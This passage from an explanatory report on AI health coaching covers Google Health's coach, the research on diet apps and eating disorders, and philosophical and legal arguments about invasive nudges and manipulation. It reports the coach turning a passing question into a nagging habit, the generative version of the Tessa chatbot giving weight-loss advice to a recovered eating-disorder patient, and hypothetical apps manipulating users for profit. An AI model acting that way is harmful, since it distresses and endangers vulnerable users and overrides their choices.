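| Lack of control | Adds a choice about display, none about memory | Offers only all or nothing |

Hiding the comments works well for someone who finds them tiresome but likes asking questions. It would help the reviewer with the supplements much less. The evening question might disappear from the Today tab, but the coach could still treat magnesium as a nightly habit when drawing up a plan or answering a question about sleep. The two settings also can't provide the middle ground that the writer who went to Romania wanted, such as messages only after walks of more than half an hour on active days, and the ability to ask for more or less nagging from week to week.

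According to Google's privacy page, data from when a feature was in use stays stored after the user switches it off. Users have to delete that data separately, by type and date. Someone who turns off the coach because it has too much information about them therefore stops getting its advice but hasn't erased any of that information.

Google has updated the app often since August. McNeal (2026), in *Google Health app 5.12 update revamps glucose, blood pressure, and resilience tracking*, describes new progress summaries from the coach and a way for people in England to import NHS records. The December update lets users rearrange the Today tab and asks new users a few questions to set it up, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Google Health 5.14 rolls out with customizable Today tab and sleep upgrades*. By December, users could hide the coach, mute its notifications, delete conversations, leave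 a fitness plan or switch the coach off. They apparently still couldn't see or edit what it remembered, since neither article mentions a way to do so.

This matters more as the coach learns about more serious things. Since November, Premium users have been able to tell it that they are pregnant, and it personalises its conversations and comments to match. Repeated mentions of a pregnancy after a miscarriage would distress a user far more than repeated mentions of an old question about magnesium. No such case has been reported, but the surgery case suggests that deleting the information might not be enough to prevent one.

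### People who like the messages

The reviewer with the supplements enjoyed much of the app. They had never wanted to study graphs over breakfast, and liked being able to read in a summary what had happened and whether it mattered. They also liked the notifications during the day, which they admitted was an "unpopular opinion". When they asked the coach to compare their sleep on days with and without exercise, it found that they had slept better on the days they skipped exercise. The difference was very small and came from a single month of data, so it may mean nothing, but they would not have looked for it themselves.

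Others came to like the app more. In Tom's Guide's *Google Health gets a lot of hate*, the writer's opinion improved after trying five particular questions, though the writer adds that the coach gets more useful only as people give it access to more of their lives. TechRadar's *New Google Health 5.02 update gets praise from Fitbit fans* describes users becoming more positive after an earlier round of fixes, though some still said that nobody wanted an AI coach.

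Two reviewers for the same website disagreed about nearly the same notifications, just as the diabetes patients had disagreed about identical monitoring scenarios. Any default Google chose would suit one of them badly. The second reviewer also disliked having the coach remember information about them, despite liking its prompts.

### How WHOOP and Apple compare

Readers can compare these products by whether the coaching is on by default, how often it prompts, what it remembers and how users can stop it. Google's coach needs consent, but once it is on, its comments appear by default. Google's November guide still describes messages in the morning, after workouts and in the evening, and an active user can get many more. The coach saves what users tell it, and they can stop it in the ways already described.

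WHOOP, which makes a screenless fitness band, gives users much more control over memory. Its app sorts stored information into seven categories, including goals, health history and mood, and uses it to shape daily recommendations. Users can read, correct or delete any entry, or turn memory off. WHOOP also says it keeps temporary matters, such as a past illness, for context without actively coaching people about them, which is roughly what Spaceghostinme was asking for. However, this is the company's description of its own product, and Google's preview also had a delete button. A stored record of someone's mood is also fairly intimate, even if it is easy to edit.

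Apple announced an AI makeover of its Health app in September 2026. The day after the presentation, TechRadar's *Google Health's mistakes are a grave warning* predicted trouble, based on Google's record rather than anyone's experience of Apple's coaching.

Apple's older prompts are simpler. By default, the Apple Watch reminds people to stand if they have been sitting for most of an hour. The reminder can arrive many times a day, more often than the messages in Google's description, but it doesn't rely on anything wearers have said, and they can switch it off separately. Workout Buddy, an AI voice that Apple introduced in 2025, uses people's fitness history but speaks only during a workout. Neither feature is likely to ask about supplements at bedtime, partly because both do less. They also can't answer a question about last month's sleep.

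### What complaints can't show

Public complaints are good evidence that a fault exists. When a reviewer, a colleague and several strangers all describe the coach turning a passing question into a habit, they are very unlikely to have all imagined it. Android Authority reported that users saw phantom workouts around the launch. Users reported them again when Google released a new watch, so that fault seems to have persisted.

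Complaints can't show how common a fault is, because a forum has no record of users who silently delete the app or of those who are content with it. Suppose 2,000 people complain online about an app with a million users. If everyone affected has posted, the fault affects 0.2% of users. If only one in fifty affected users has posted, it affects 10%.

News coverage can make this worse because articles repeat the same few striking stories, some of which may not be true. Gear Patrol, a consumer products magazine, looked at screenshots in which the coach appeared to swear at a user and bring up erotic roleplay. It couldn't tell whether the screenshots were real or, if so, whether the users had provoked the replies with strange questions.

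Reviewers have different limitations, since they know a lot about gadgets, often try several at once, and are looking for something to write about. None of these accounts include health measurements either, so we can't tell whether a person whom the coach annoyed for three months slept better or worse because of it.

### Shame and compulsive tracking

Researchers have studied the harms of diet and fitness apps more carefully, though mostly in calorie counters and step trackers that have no AI coach. One of the larger studies still relied on complaints. In 2025, a team from University College London and Loughborough University used machine learning to sort 58,881 social media posts about five profitable fitness apps, and analysed the 13,799 that were negative. People described shame at logging unhealthy food, irritation at notifications and disappointment at missing targets set by an algorithm.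 The negative posts make up 23% of the total, but many will have been about something other than shame, so this figure doesn't measure how many users felt ashamed.

In surveys, people who track calories report more symptoms of eating disorders. Simpson and Mazzeo (2017), in *Calorie counting and fitness tracking technology*, surveyed 493 students. Those who used calorie trackers were more worried about eating and restricted their food more, even after the researchers adjusted for body mass index. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it can't show whether trackers cause the worry or worried people download trackers.

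The two best-known trials both tested MyFitnessPal, a popular calorie-counting app, and found no harm. Hahn and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 200 female students to use the app for about a month or carry on as usual, and found no effect on eating disorder risk, anxiety or depression. Jospe and colleagues (2018) assigned 250 adults who were trying to lose weight to one of four kinds of monitoring, including the app, or to none. After a year, disordered eating was no more common in any monitored group than in the unmonitored one.

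These results are reassuring for most users, but they don't cover the people most likely to be harmed. Hahn's team enrolled only women with a low risk of eating disorders, which was the ethical choice. The trials were also too small to rule out rare harms. If an app seriously harmed one user in a hundred, there would be a 37% chance that a group of 100 contained no such case ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$).

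### When the advice reaches people with eating disorders

The findings are much worse for people who already have an eating disorder. *My Fitness Pal calorie tracker usage in the eating disorders* (Levinson, Fewell and Brosof, 2017) surveyed 105 people with a diagnosis. About 75% had used the app, and 73% of those users, or a little over half of the whole sample, thought it had contributed to their disorder. These answers don't prove that the app caused harm, since they are the users' own views and some might have counted calories on paper without it, but they are reason enough to be suspicious of it.

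For *Effects of diet and fitness apps on eating disorder behaviours*, Eikey (2021) interviewed 24 people with eating disorders. The participants described fixating on the numbers, feeling dependent on the app, and getting a strong sense of achievement from staying under a calorie limit. Some were motivated by warnings, such as a notice that they were eating too little. This is a problem for any system that learns from users' responses, because a user who logs every meal, exceeds every step goal and keeps losing weight might not find the app invasive and would look like a success.

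Tessa, a chatbot from the years before LLM coaches were common, shows how ordinary lifestyle advice can reach the wrong people. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered it on its website to help prevent eating disorders. Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) had found decent evidence for it. They randomised 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to use Tessa or join a waiting list, and those who used it became less preoccupied with their weight and shape. The version they tested chose from replies that experts had written.

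The company running Tessa later added generative AI. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, reported that it had advised her to lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day. The charity took the chatbot down. The good trial result didn't show that this version was safe, because the trial had tested an earlier one. The advice itself was not unusual. Participants in the Personal Diet Study in New York also had a target of 500 fewer calories a day, which was sensible for overweight adults with raised blood sugar.

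A coach can avoid this mistake only if it has information about the user's condition, but many people with eating disorders have no diagnosis or don't want to disclose one. Google tells people in its instructions not to use the coach for a serious disease or condition. Users with an eating disorder therefore have to recognise that they have one, read the warning and stop using an app that is praising their progress.

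## Philosophical arguments about invasiveness and autonomy

Many of Google's customers found the coach intrusive, but it was not invasive by the usual medical definition, because a message on a phone doesn't cut or enter the body. Medical ethicists disagree about whether advice can be invasive at all, and philosophers disagree about whether an app that steers people towards better health supports or undermines their autonomy. These disputes need separate answers, because whether a user feels invaded by an app doesn't determine whether the app is ethically acceptable.

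### Can advice be invasive?

On the standard account, a medical intervention is invasive if and only if it breaks the skin or inserts an object into the body. Surgery and breathing tubes are invasive, but a conversation about smoking isn't, however upsetting. In *What makes a medical intervention invasive?*, De Marco, Simons, Forsberg and Douglas (2023) argue that this account misses three features of how people already use the word.

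People talk about degrees of invasiveness, as in "minimally invasive" surgery, whereas skin is either broken or not. They also judge how invasive an intervention is by comparing it with the alternatives. For example, "non-invasive prenatal testing" requires a needle in the mother's arm, but a common alternative requires one in the womb. Critics reply that the name refers to the fetus, which the blood test doesn't touch. People also call some interventions invasive because of their effects on the mind. *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare* gives the example of brain stimulation through the scalp, which barely interferes with the body but can count as invasive because it affects emotions and behaviour.

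De Marco and colleagues therefore distinguish two properties. Basic invasiveness is how far an intervention intrudes, physically or mentally, and it comes in degrees. Threshold invasiveness is a yes-or-no matter of whether the intervention intrudes enough to earn the label, and how much is enough can depend on the alternatives. If $b(x)$ is the basic invasiveness of an intervention $x$ and $t$ is the threshold, then

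$$x \text{ is invasive} \iff b(x) > t$$

Suppose a clinic is considering a phone coach that learns when a smoker usually has cravings and sends a message at those times. On an invented scale of mental invasiveness from 0 to 10, a leaflet scores 0, the phone coach 5, and a nurse who rings every evening to count the day's cigarettes 7. If the clinic normally hands out leaflets, the threshold for counting as invasive might be 2, and the coach would be invasive. If the nurse normally rings, the threshold might be 6, and staff could fairly offer the same coach, with the same messages and the same score, as the non-invasive option.

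De Marco and colleagues present their account as a starting point, and it is hard to see how anyone would assign the numbers it needs. The more physically invasive of two options can also be the less mentally invasive one. The Dutch heart patients who preferred an implanted chip to cameras at home chose the option that is more invasive on the standard account.

### Does it matter that the advice is unwanted?

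In *If we expand the criteria for what makes a medical intervention invasive*, Affleck, Cons and Kolstoe object that mental invasiveness exists only when someone doesn't want the intervention. A surgeon's cut is invasive even if the patient is grateful for it. If messages worked the same way, the word would be useless, because everything people see and hear passes from outside to inside and would count as invasive. If only distressing messages count, then invasiveness is a kind of harm, which De Marco's team said it did not mean. Affleck and colleagues think psychological interventions are different from physical ones, but not less serious.

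This argument treats "unwanted" and "harmful" as the same thing. But a stranger who reads someone's diary and puts it back has done something unwanted, even if the owner never finds out or suffers for it. People can also ask for messages that distress them, such as an honest estimate of what smoking has done to their lungs. So mental invasiveness can depend on what a person wants without being the same as distress.

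Experienced invasiveness depends by definition on what the user wants. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the word "invasive" is used for. A hospital that classifies procedures by their risks needs it to mean the same for every patient. But pain also depends on the person, and doctors don't consider it a confused idea for that reason.

Judging invasiveness by users' experience misses intrusions that nobody notices. An app that secretly logs its user's visits to a tobacconist doesn't feel invasive to that user. To explain why the logging is wrong, we also have to ask whether the user gave permission. Some philosophers discuss this in terms of decisional privacy, a person's claim to make certain choices without interference or comment from people who have no business interfering. For example, a husband may comment on his wife's third glass of wine, but her employer may not, even if both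 saw her pour it.

Ethicists who defend a right to mental integrity, roughly a right against interference with one's mind, have to explain why ordinary conversation doesn't violate it. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* discusses Douglas and Forsberg's proposal that only significant interference without consent violates the right. They compare minor interference to waving a hand near someone's arm so that the hairs move, which doesn't violate the person's right to bodily integrity. A single unwanted reminder to stand up is probably just as trivial, but several a day for a year may not be, and the proposal doesn't make clear whether to judge the reminders individually or together.

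Others doubt that such a right is needed. Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel argue that more familiar rights already cover these wrongs and that people have no general duty to leave each other's minds alone. Aas responds to them in *In defence of mental integrity*. *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* offers a reason to think familiar wrongs don't cover everything. In its example, a neuroscientist secretly changes someone's beliefs by stimulating their brain. On some influential theories, this counts as manipulation only if the resulting beliefs are false or irrational, but it seems wrong either way.

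Even if mental invasiveness is a coherent idea, it may not help patients make decisions. Slack and Higgins (2024), in *Rethinking medical invasiveness in the clinical encounter*, agree that the standard account doesn't capture how people use the word, but doubt that the revised one would improve conversations between clinicians and patients. Affleck and colleagues, who sit on a research ethics committee, have a similar doubt about interviews on subjects such as suicidal thoughts. They tell researchers to warn participants about possible distress and provide links to support, and they can't see how calling the research "mentally invasive" would improve on that. They are probably right about what to tell patients, since "This app will message you when it predicts you want a cigarette" is more useful to a smoker than a warning about mental invasiveness.

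### How tailored advice can support autonomy

People often fail to live by their own values even when nobody interferes with them. Someone who wants to stop smoking may light a cigarette before remembering the plan. If the goal is their own, a well-timed prompt that helps them act on it gives them more control over their life. Some people use apps to nudge themselves, setting up reminders not to smoke much as they might stop keeping cigarettes in the house.

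The other main argument is that nobody chooses in neutral surroundings. A smoker walks past shops that sell tobacco and sits with friends who offer it, and switching off the app doesn't remove these influences. Tiribelli and Calvaresi (2024) note in *Rethinking Health Recommender Systems for Active Aging* that commercial recommendation systems have also contributed to unhealthy habits, such as eating too much sugary food. A health app might therefore offset some of these influences.

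The first argument works only if the app pursues the person's own goal. Someone may want to walk more in order to see friends, while the app counts only steps and gives equal credit for laps of a car park. The second argument shows that some influence is inevitable, but not that every additional influence is acceptable. An app, unlike a tobacconist's window, can learn that a particular person finds temptation hardest to resist on Thursdays after work.

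### Hypernudging

The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for a nudge that is continually adjusted to one person using data about them. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump stays where it is and slows ambulances as well as speeding drivers. Google Maps suggests a route and, if the driver ignores it, suggests another based on the car's new position and the traffic.

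Three feedback loops make this possible. In a walking app, they would work like this:

- The app changes its suggestions as the user's behaviour and surroundings change.
- The user's data goes back to the company, which can store it and use it for other purposes.
- The app also changes its suggestions in the light of trends among all its users.

Yeung's main objection is that many nudges exploit lapses in reasoning, and so treat people as objects to steer instead of persuading them. A hypernudge makes this worse because the user can't inspect the algorithm. A company can also change the choices of millions of people at once, and may do so in its own interest.

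Yeung argues that companies can't rely on users' agreement to the terms, because hardly anyone reads them, and cites an estimate that reading every online privacy policy one encounters would take 244 hours a year, or about 40 minutes a day. People also can't agree to uses of their data that the company hasn't thought of yet. Even someone who read the policy and accepted the data collection would not have agreed to be deceived unless the company had also disclosed the technique itself.

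Yeung imagines a cafeteria with a notice at the door explaining that the healthier dishes are at the front so that customers will be more likely to choose them. The notice would make the nudge honest, particularly if customers could eat elsewhere, but Yeung expects it would also make it less effective. If so, designers have a reason not to disclose their nudges. This may be less of a problem for messages than for food placement. Hofer's participants still preferred the LLM's messages after learning how they were made, although the team didn't test whether the messages still worked.

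Google Maps also provides an argument against Yeung. Most drivers don't think the app violates their autonomy when it recalculates a route, because they chose the destination. An app that keeps adjusting its advice to help someone quit smoking could be just as unobjectionable if quitting was the user's idea. Yeung's objection would still apply to apps that also choose the user's goal, or that change their advice to benefit an advertiser.

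Hypernudges are also probably less powerful than Yeung suggests, at least in health. In PEARL, the large exercise trial, learned nudges got people to walk only slightly more than random nudges did. An influence that weak leaves people largely free to do as they like. However, a weak influence can still be disrespectful, as a failed attempt to trick someone is, and later systems may be much more persuasive.

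Yeung's deeper worry, which consent doesn't address, is that technology helps to form people's preferences. Liberal political theorists tend to treat people as having settled preferences and ask whether anyone has interfered with them. But without being deceived or pressured, someone who has used a step counter for a year might consider a day wasted because they took few steps, even if they went for a long swim. Parents, doctors and football clubs shape people's preferences too, so this objection requires a way to distinguish good influences from bad ones. A plausible test is whether the person would still endorse the new preference after learning how they acquired it.

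### When the company has its own goals

In *Between Empowerment and Manipulation*, Sax (2021) focuses on popular commercial health apps. Under the definition Sax uses, manipulators deliberately get into a person's decision-making and turn it to their own ends. They do this by targeting a weakness they know or suspect the person has, and they don't intend to be fully transparent about it.

Sax argues that the economics of apps make this likely. Almost everyone wants to be healthy, but "healthy" is vague, so a company can always suggest doing more. It earns money when people keep coming back, pay for upgrades and supply data. It can use the data, along with ongoing experiments on the app, to learn what brings each person back. Users may know in general that this happens, but they usually can't tell what the company has learned about them or how it uses that knowledge.

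A company can reply that its interests match the user's, since people won't keep paying for an app that does nothing for them. Sax doesn't deny that such apps can help, and claims only that they have the potential to manipulate. How closely the interests match depends on the habit. Someone who likes running may happily pay for a running app for twenty years. But a smoker who quits for good no longer needs a quitting app, so a company that charges by the month loses a customer when the app succeeds, and has a reason to give that customer something else to worry about.

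Advice doesn't have to be given for profit to be manipulative. A clinic could exaggerate the danger of smoking to meet a target, and might be paid for the result under a scheme such as Medicare's ACCESS. Honest advice also doesn't become manipulative just because a company profits from it. A good test is whether the company would be willing to tell the user why it sent a message when it did. It could easily say "you usually smoke at this time", but would find it harder to admit "you haven't opened the app for a week and your subscription is up for renewal".

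### Paternalism by an app

An app that really puts the user's health first may still be paternalistic. *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps* (Kühler, 2021) starts from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's definition, under which interfering with someone without their consent is paternalistic only if it is done because of a belief that it will do them good.

Apps don't have beliefs about what is good for people, at least in the ordinary sense, so Kühler loosens the definition of paternalism. The app only has to behave as if it had such a belief, by pursuing a measurable goal labelled "health". Most apps can't physically stop people from doing things, but they can affect decisions by making some options easy and leaving others out.

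Consent is the difficult part because people usually install these apps themselves. Kühler argues that agreeing to use an app doesn't mean agreeing to everything it does. For example, an app might infer that someone has a food intolerance and remove the food from its recipes without telling them. The user may be better off, but can't have agreed to something they don't know about. Kühler compares this to a friend who has permission to give us advice. We could still complain if the friend hid a good option because they thought it would be bad for us.

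Nobody could give useful advice if they had to ask permission for each sentence, and people often hire a coach because they want to rely on the coach's judgment. Users authorise a role with limits, so each influence should be judged by whether it stays within those limits. A recipe app can leave out a food because of a suspected intolerance and stay within its role if it tells the user, but doing so secretly probably exceeds that role because the user would expect to be told.

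Kühler also objects that developers fix the goal in advance. Philosophers distinguish weak paternalism, which interferes only with how people pursue their goals, from strong paternalism, which interferes with the goals themselves. In Kühler's example, a friend who orders you a taxi because the bus would make you late for a concert is weakly paternalistic, while a friend who keeps you at home because they think the concert is a waste of time is strongly paternalistic. A health app has no other goals to weigh against health, so it can't account for a birthday dinner mattering more to someone than a calorie limit.

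This argument was more convincing in 2021 than it is now, because an LLM coach can ask what a dinner means to the user and adjust its advice. But a coach can adapt its conversation while its goal stays fixed. In HealthGuru, the chatbot could accommodate a refusal while the bandit algorithm kept learning from sleep scores.

Kühler's claim that the app itself is the paternalist is less persuasive. Kühler compares an insurer that makes patients use an app to parents who ask an older child to look after a younger one, and argues that the older child becomes a paternalist too. But unlike an older child, an app can't answer for what it does. Whatever we call the app, the people who chose its goal and decided what users would see are the ones who owe an explanation.

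### What developers mean by autonomy

Tiribelli and Calvaresi are more concerned with the options people end up with than with who guides their choices. They argue that systems that recommend healthy habits to older people can strengthen autonomy by improving self-control and independence, but can also weaken it by narrowing the range of foods they suggest or by giving medically correct advice that conflicts with a person's moral or cultural values. Users typically can't ask why they got a recommendation. Tiribelli and Calvaresi consider persuasion legitimate if, unlike manipulation and coercion, it leaves people free to choose among known alternatives.

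Most of these problems are faults that developers could fix, so they don't count against tailored advice itself. But the fixes can conflict. An app can respect someone's religion or family customs only if it has information about them, so better advice may require less privacy. Longer lists of options aren't always welcome either, since some people found 20 life goals too many to choose from.

A study of developers suggests that the meaning of "autonomy" can change during design. In *Digital ‘solutions’ to unhealthy lifestyle ‘problems’*, Adams and Niezen (2016) followed two Dutch teams building electronic lifestyle coaches. The researchers sat in on meetings for two to three months, read internal documents, interviewed project leaders and held workshops. The developers and their funders talked about three kinds of risk: that unhealthy habits would overburden the health system, that the coach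 wouldn't work, and that it would threaten users' personal values.

Adams and Niezen argue that this way of talking builds certain values into the product and redefines responsibility and autonomy. If unhealthy people are a risk to everyone else, looking after oneself becomes a duty. A good user is then someone who freely follows the coach's recommendations, and declining them looks irresponsible. Adams and Niezen connect this to earlier work that describes public health policy as "voluntary compulsion".

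The study covers only two products from more than a decade ago, and Adams and Niezen acknowledge that ideas about risk may change once people start using them. People who share the cost of health care can also reasonably care about each other's habits. But saving money for others is a different justification from helping the user. If an app is meant to do both, its developers should tell users, because someone might accept a prompt meant to help them but refuse one meant to save their insurer money.

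### A smoker who asked for help

Suppose a woman who wants to stop smoking installs an app, keeps a diary of her cigarettes, and asks for a message whenever a craving is likely. Three weeks later, she steps onto her balcony one evening after a bad day at work. She is furious when her phone buzzes with a message that the craving will probably pass in a few minutes and a suggestion that she try a short walk.

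The message feels invasive, but she asked for it, and it arrived at the sort of moment she had in mind. Her annoyance doesn't cancel her request. People who ask a friend to drag them out of bed for a run may resent it at the time and be grateful later. Philosophers call such arrangements Ulysses contracts, after the hero who told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

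Suppose a smoker asked a health app in January to message her during cravings, and the messages now annoy her. Her earlier consent still covers them if she understood that they would come when she least wanted them, if they stay within the subject and data she agreed to, and if her annoyance is a passing mood rather than a change of mind. The last condition is the hardest to check, because "leave me alone" could mean either. If she says it during a craving, it may be the reaction she wanted help with. But if she still says it at breakfast the next day, she has withdrawn her request, and the app should stop even if she is likely to start smoking more.

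An app can't reliably tell these apart, so it should generally stop when she tells it to and perhaps ask again in the morning. She can switch the messages back on if it stops by mistake, but continuing by mistake overrides an adult's decision about her own life. She could choose a stricter rule for herself, such as a day's delay before she can cancel. That would be a genuine Ulysses contract, unlike a delay the company imposed on everyone, which users would not have chosen.

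#### Varying the consent

Now suppose that her clinic enrolled her, and that she agreed because she thought refusing would annoy her doctor. The app sends the same message, but she never really asked for it in January, so the app isn't carrying out an earlier wish of hers. Her resentment then counts as an objection, not just a passing mood.

A patient may freely ask an app to help her quit smoking, but the app then finds that she smokes more when she drinks, and starts to comment on her wine. The comments could well help her to quit. But she agreed to discuss cigarettes, and as Kühler points out, general consent to an app doesn't cover every way it influences her. The app could ask whether she wants advice about alcohol as well.

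#### Varying the accuracy

She agreed to messages during cravings, and the app has to guess when those are. Suppose it checks 100 times and she has a craving on 10 of those occasions. It detects 8 of the 10, and raises a false alarm on 9 of the other 90:

$$\frac{\text{messages during a craving}}{\text{all messages}} = \frac{8}{8 + 9} \approx 47\%$$

An app that is right about 90% of the time would therefore send more than half of its messages when she wasn't craving a cigarette, and some of these might remind her of smoking. She could reasonably object that she didn't sign up for this. But the accurate messages may bother her more than the false alarms, because they can feel as if someone has read her mind. Greater accuracy would make the messages easier to justify, but it wouldn't necessarily make them feel less invasive.

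#### Varying the ease of stopping

The economist Richard Thaler, who popularised nudges with Cass Sunstein, has proposed that a good nudge should be open, easy to opt out of (ideally with one click) and likely to make the person better off. If the woman can silence the messages from the notification itself, each day she leaves them on is weak evidence that she still wants them, but it is no evidence if the switch is in a menu she has never seen.

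There is reason to be careful with defaults, which work largely because people don't get round to changing them. In *An experimental investigation into whether choice architecture interventions are considered ethical*, participants judged defaults less acceptable, and more of a threat to autonomy, than the other nudges they considered.

An app that learns from a patient's behaviour raises a further problem, because it can use her refusal to decide how to try again. If she mutes the nine o'clock message and the app moves it to half past eight, it is rerouting her as Google Maps reroutes a driver who misses a turning. The driver still wants to reach the destination, whereas the patient may not share the app's goal.

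#### Varying who profits

Finally, suppose the message recommends a particular brand of nicotine gum, and the manufacturer pays the app's company for each sale. Nicotine gum helps people quit, so the advice may be sound. But the company has used her craving, which it learned about because she asked for help with it, to sell her something. This fits Sax's definition of manipulation if the company hides the payment. Disclosing the payment would reveal the motive, but it is hard to read a disclosure carefully during a craving. Tiribelli and Calvaresi describe older people trying to quit through social media campaigns as emotionally vulnerable and therefore especially exposed to manipulation.

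A free app from a public clinic avoids this conflict, but it can still be inaccurate, hard to switch off or imposed on someone who never wanted it.

### Why effectiveness isn't enough

Suppose two versions of the app help equally many people quit. One sends the message about the walk, and the other falsely tells the woman that her last scan looked worrying. The second version wrongs her even if she never smokes again, and comparing quit rates can't show this because they are the same. The false message would still be wrong if it helped slightly more people quit.

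Not everyone gives autonomy this much weight. Kühler cites the philosopher Sarah Conly, whose book *Against Autonomy* defends even coercive paternalism. Smoking is a good case for that view because it kills many people who wish they had never started. But someone who accepts the view still has to count resentment, lost trust and abandoned apps as drawbacks, so they too need to know more than how many users quit smoking to judge an app.

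Two tests from the debate about forced brain stimulation in forensic psychiatry can help weigh an app's benefit against its intrusion. An intervention meets the subsidiarity test if nothing less intrusive would achieve the same result, and the proportionality test if its benefit is large enough to justify the intrusion that remains. An app can fail the subsidiarity test even if it works, as the stress app *Healthy Mind* did when its sensor-timed notifications proved no better than daily ones.

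Proportionality is harder to judge, partly because the people who benefit are not always the ones who put up with the intrusion. If the difference in quit rates in the Spanish chatbot trial (26% against 19%) is real, the number of users for each additional person who quits is

$$\frac{1}{0.26 - 0.19} \approx 14$$

Of those 14 people, one quits because of the chatbot, two or three would have quit anyway, and ten or eleven have no confirmed success. An equally effective app that sent four messages a day would send about 10,000 over six months for each additional person who quits, mostly to people who didn't benefit from them. That may still be worthwhile, since giving up smoking can add years to a life and a message takes seconds. But the total can't establish whether the messages are worthwhile for any one of the 14. In surveys, patients disagreed widely about how much benefit would make up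 for the same monitoring, so a designer can't settle this with an average either.

People are entitled to accept an intervention whose burden outweighs its likely benefit. If the woman on the balcony wants forty messages a day for a small chance of quitting, she can choose that even if the app fails the two tests. The tests matter more when a clinic or an insurer chooses for her, because then nobody has asked her whether the messages are worth it.

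The balance can also change over time. If she is still smoking in July, after about 700 messages, the next one is probably less likely to help than the first, and it interrupts her just as much. Her request in January was a reason to try, but by July the app should ask whether she wants to continue.

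## What the law requires of personalised health advice

If a user tells the company behind a health app to stop sending personalised advice and it continues, the company is probably breaking European data protection law, because it is using the person's health data without consent. In much of the United States, it might not be breaking any law. Both legal systems have rules on health data, medical claims and deception, but neither has a general limit on how often an app may prompt people, so users may resent advice that is both lawful and accurate.

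### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
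- The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine under the EU AI Act is €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the Act's recent amendments.

The last condition excludes most lifestyle advice. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give two examples close to the apps discussed here. In one, a well-being chatbot exploits users' weaknesses and gets them to do dangerous things, such as exercising excessively without rest or water. If some users are likely to follow the advice and come to serious harm, the ban applies even if the provider never intended that harm. In the other, a chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking. The Commission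 considers this outside the ban, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it.

The ban is therefore much narrower than most philosophical accounts of manipulation. An app that lied about a scan to get a smoker to quit might not violate it, although the company could still be liable under consumer law, which prohibits misleading claims.

A second ban covers AI that exploits a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Like the first, it applies only where there is significant harm. A long-term eating disorder might count as a disability, but a week of bad sleep would not.

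### Health data, consent and deletion

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affects far more apps. This account describes the regulation as the EU adopted it in 2016, though the European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025.

The GDPR prohibits companies from using health data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. For a commercial lifestyle app, the exception is usually explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the protected categories to include sensitive facts that a company could infer from other data, so the rule still applies if an app infers an illness instead of asking about it.

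Consent has to be for a specific purpose, so someone who agrees to see a graph of their sleep hasn't agreed to let the app infer their mood from the same data. Users must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. A clinic may not need consent, because a separate exception lets health professionals use data to provide care.

Under the GDPR, profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, and most personalisation of health advice qualifies. Users have a right to object to profiling, but only if the company relies on its own "legitimate interests" or a public body relies on its public task. If the company relies on consent, users can withdraw that consent instead. They can always object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions, but only if they have legal or similarly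 significant effects. This restriction would cover refusing someone insurance but not suggesting a meal.

Users can also demand that a company correct wrong data, or delete data it no longer has grounds to keep, even if the app has no button for this. A European user whose coach kept planning around an old operation could ask the company in writing to remove that information, including notes the coach had made. The company normally has a month to respond, and the coach may keep bringing up the operation in the meantime.

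### When an app becomes a medical device

In the EU, an app is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating a disease. Software intended for lifestyle and well-being is not a medical device. The maker's label, instructions and advertising determine the intended purpose, so two apps with the same code can be classified differently. An app advertised as helping users understand their sleep is probably a wellness product, while one advertised as detecting early signs of depression is a medical device.

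The maker of a device must show that it is safe and performs as claimed, evaluate the clinical evidence, and monitor problems after launch. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually also needs approval from an independent body. These duties would help with the coach's poor advice more than with its unwanted presence, since a device that meets them all can still send ten messages a day. The Commission proposed revising the device rules in December 2025, including how they classify software.

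An AI app that needs this outside approval also counts as "high-risk" under the AI Act, so its provider must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed these duties by a year for products such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. It also postponed them for the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendments withdrew nothing that already applied. They added bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

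The same amendments narrowed the definition of "safety component", so AI used only for convenience or user assistance generally no longer counts as one. This could help makers of a device with an added chat feature, but probably not makers of an app that is itself the device.

In 2016, the United States Congress excluded from the definition of a device any software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further in its guidance on general wellness products, revised in January 2026. It doesn't intend to enforce device rules against low-risk products that make claims about general health, such as managing weight, stress or sleep. The same applies to low-risk products that claim healthy habits may reduce the risk of a chronic disease, or help people live well with it, if doctors widely accept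 the connection.

The January revision relaxed the FDA's guidance on wearables. In July 2025, the agency had warned WHOOP that its fitness band's blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device. Under the revised guidance, a sensor that estimates blood pressure can be a wellness product if its maker intends it only for wellness, makes no diagnostic or treatment claims, and meets other conditions, such as validating values that resemble clinical readings.

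To count as low-risk, a wellness product must also be non-invasive. The FDA takes this to mean that the product doesn't pierce the skin, so an app that comments on its user's weight every hour meets the requirement.

### Privacy outside the clinic in the United States

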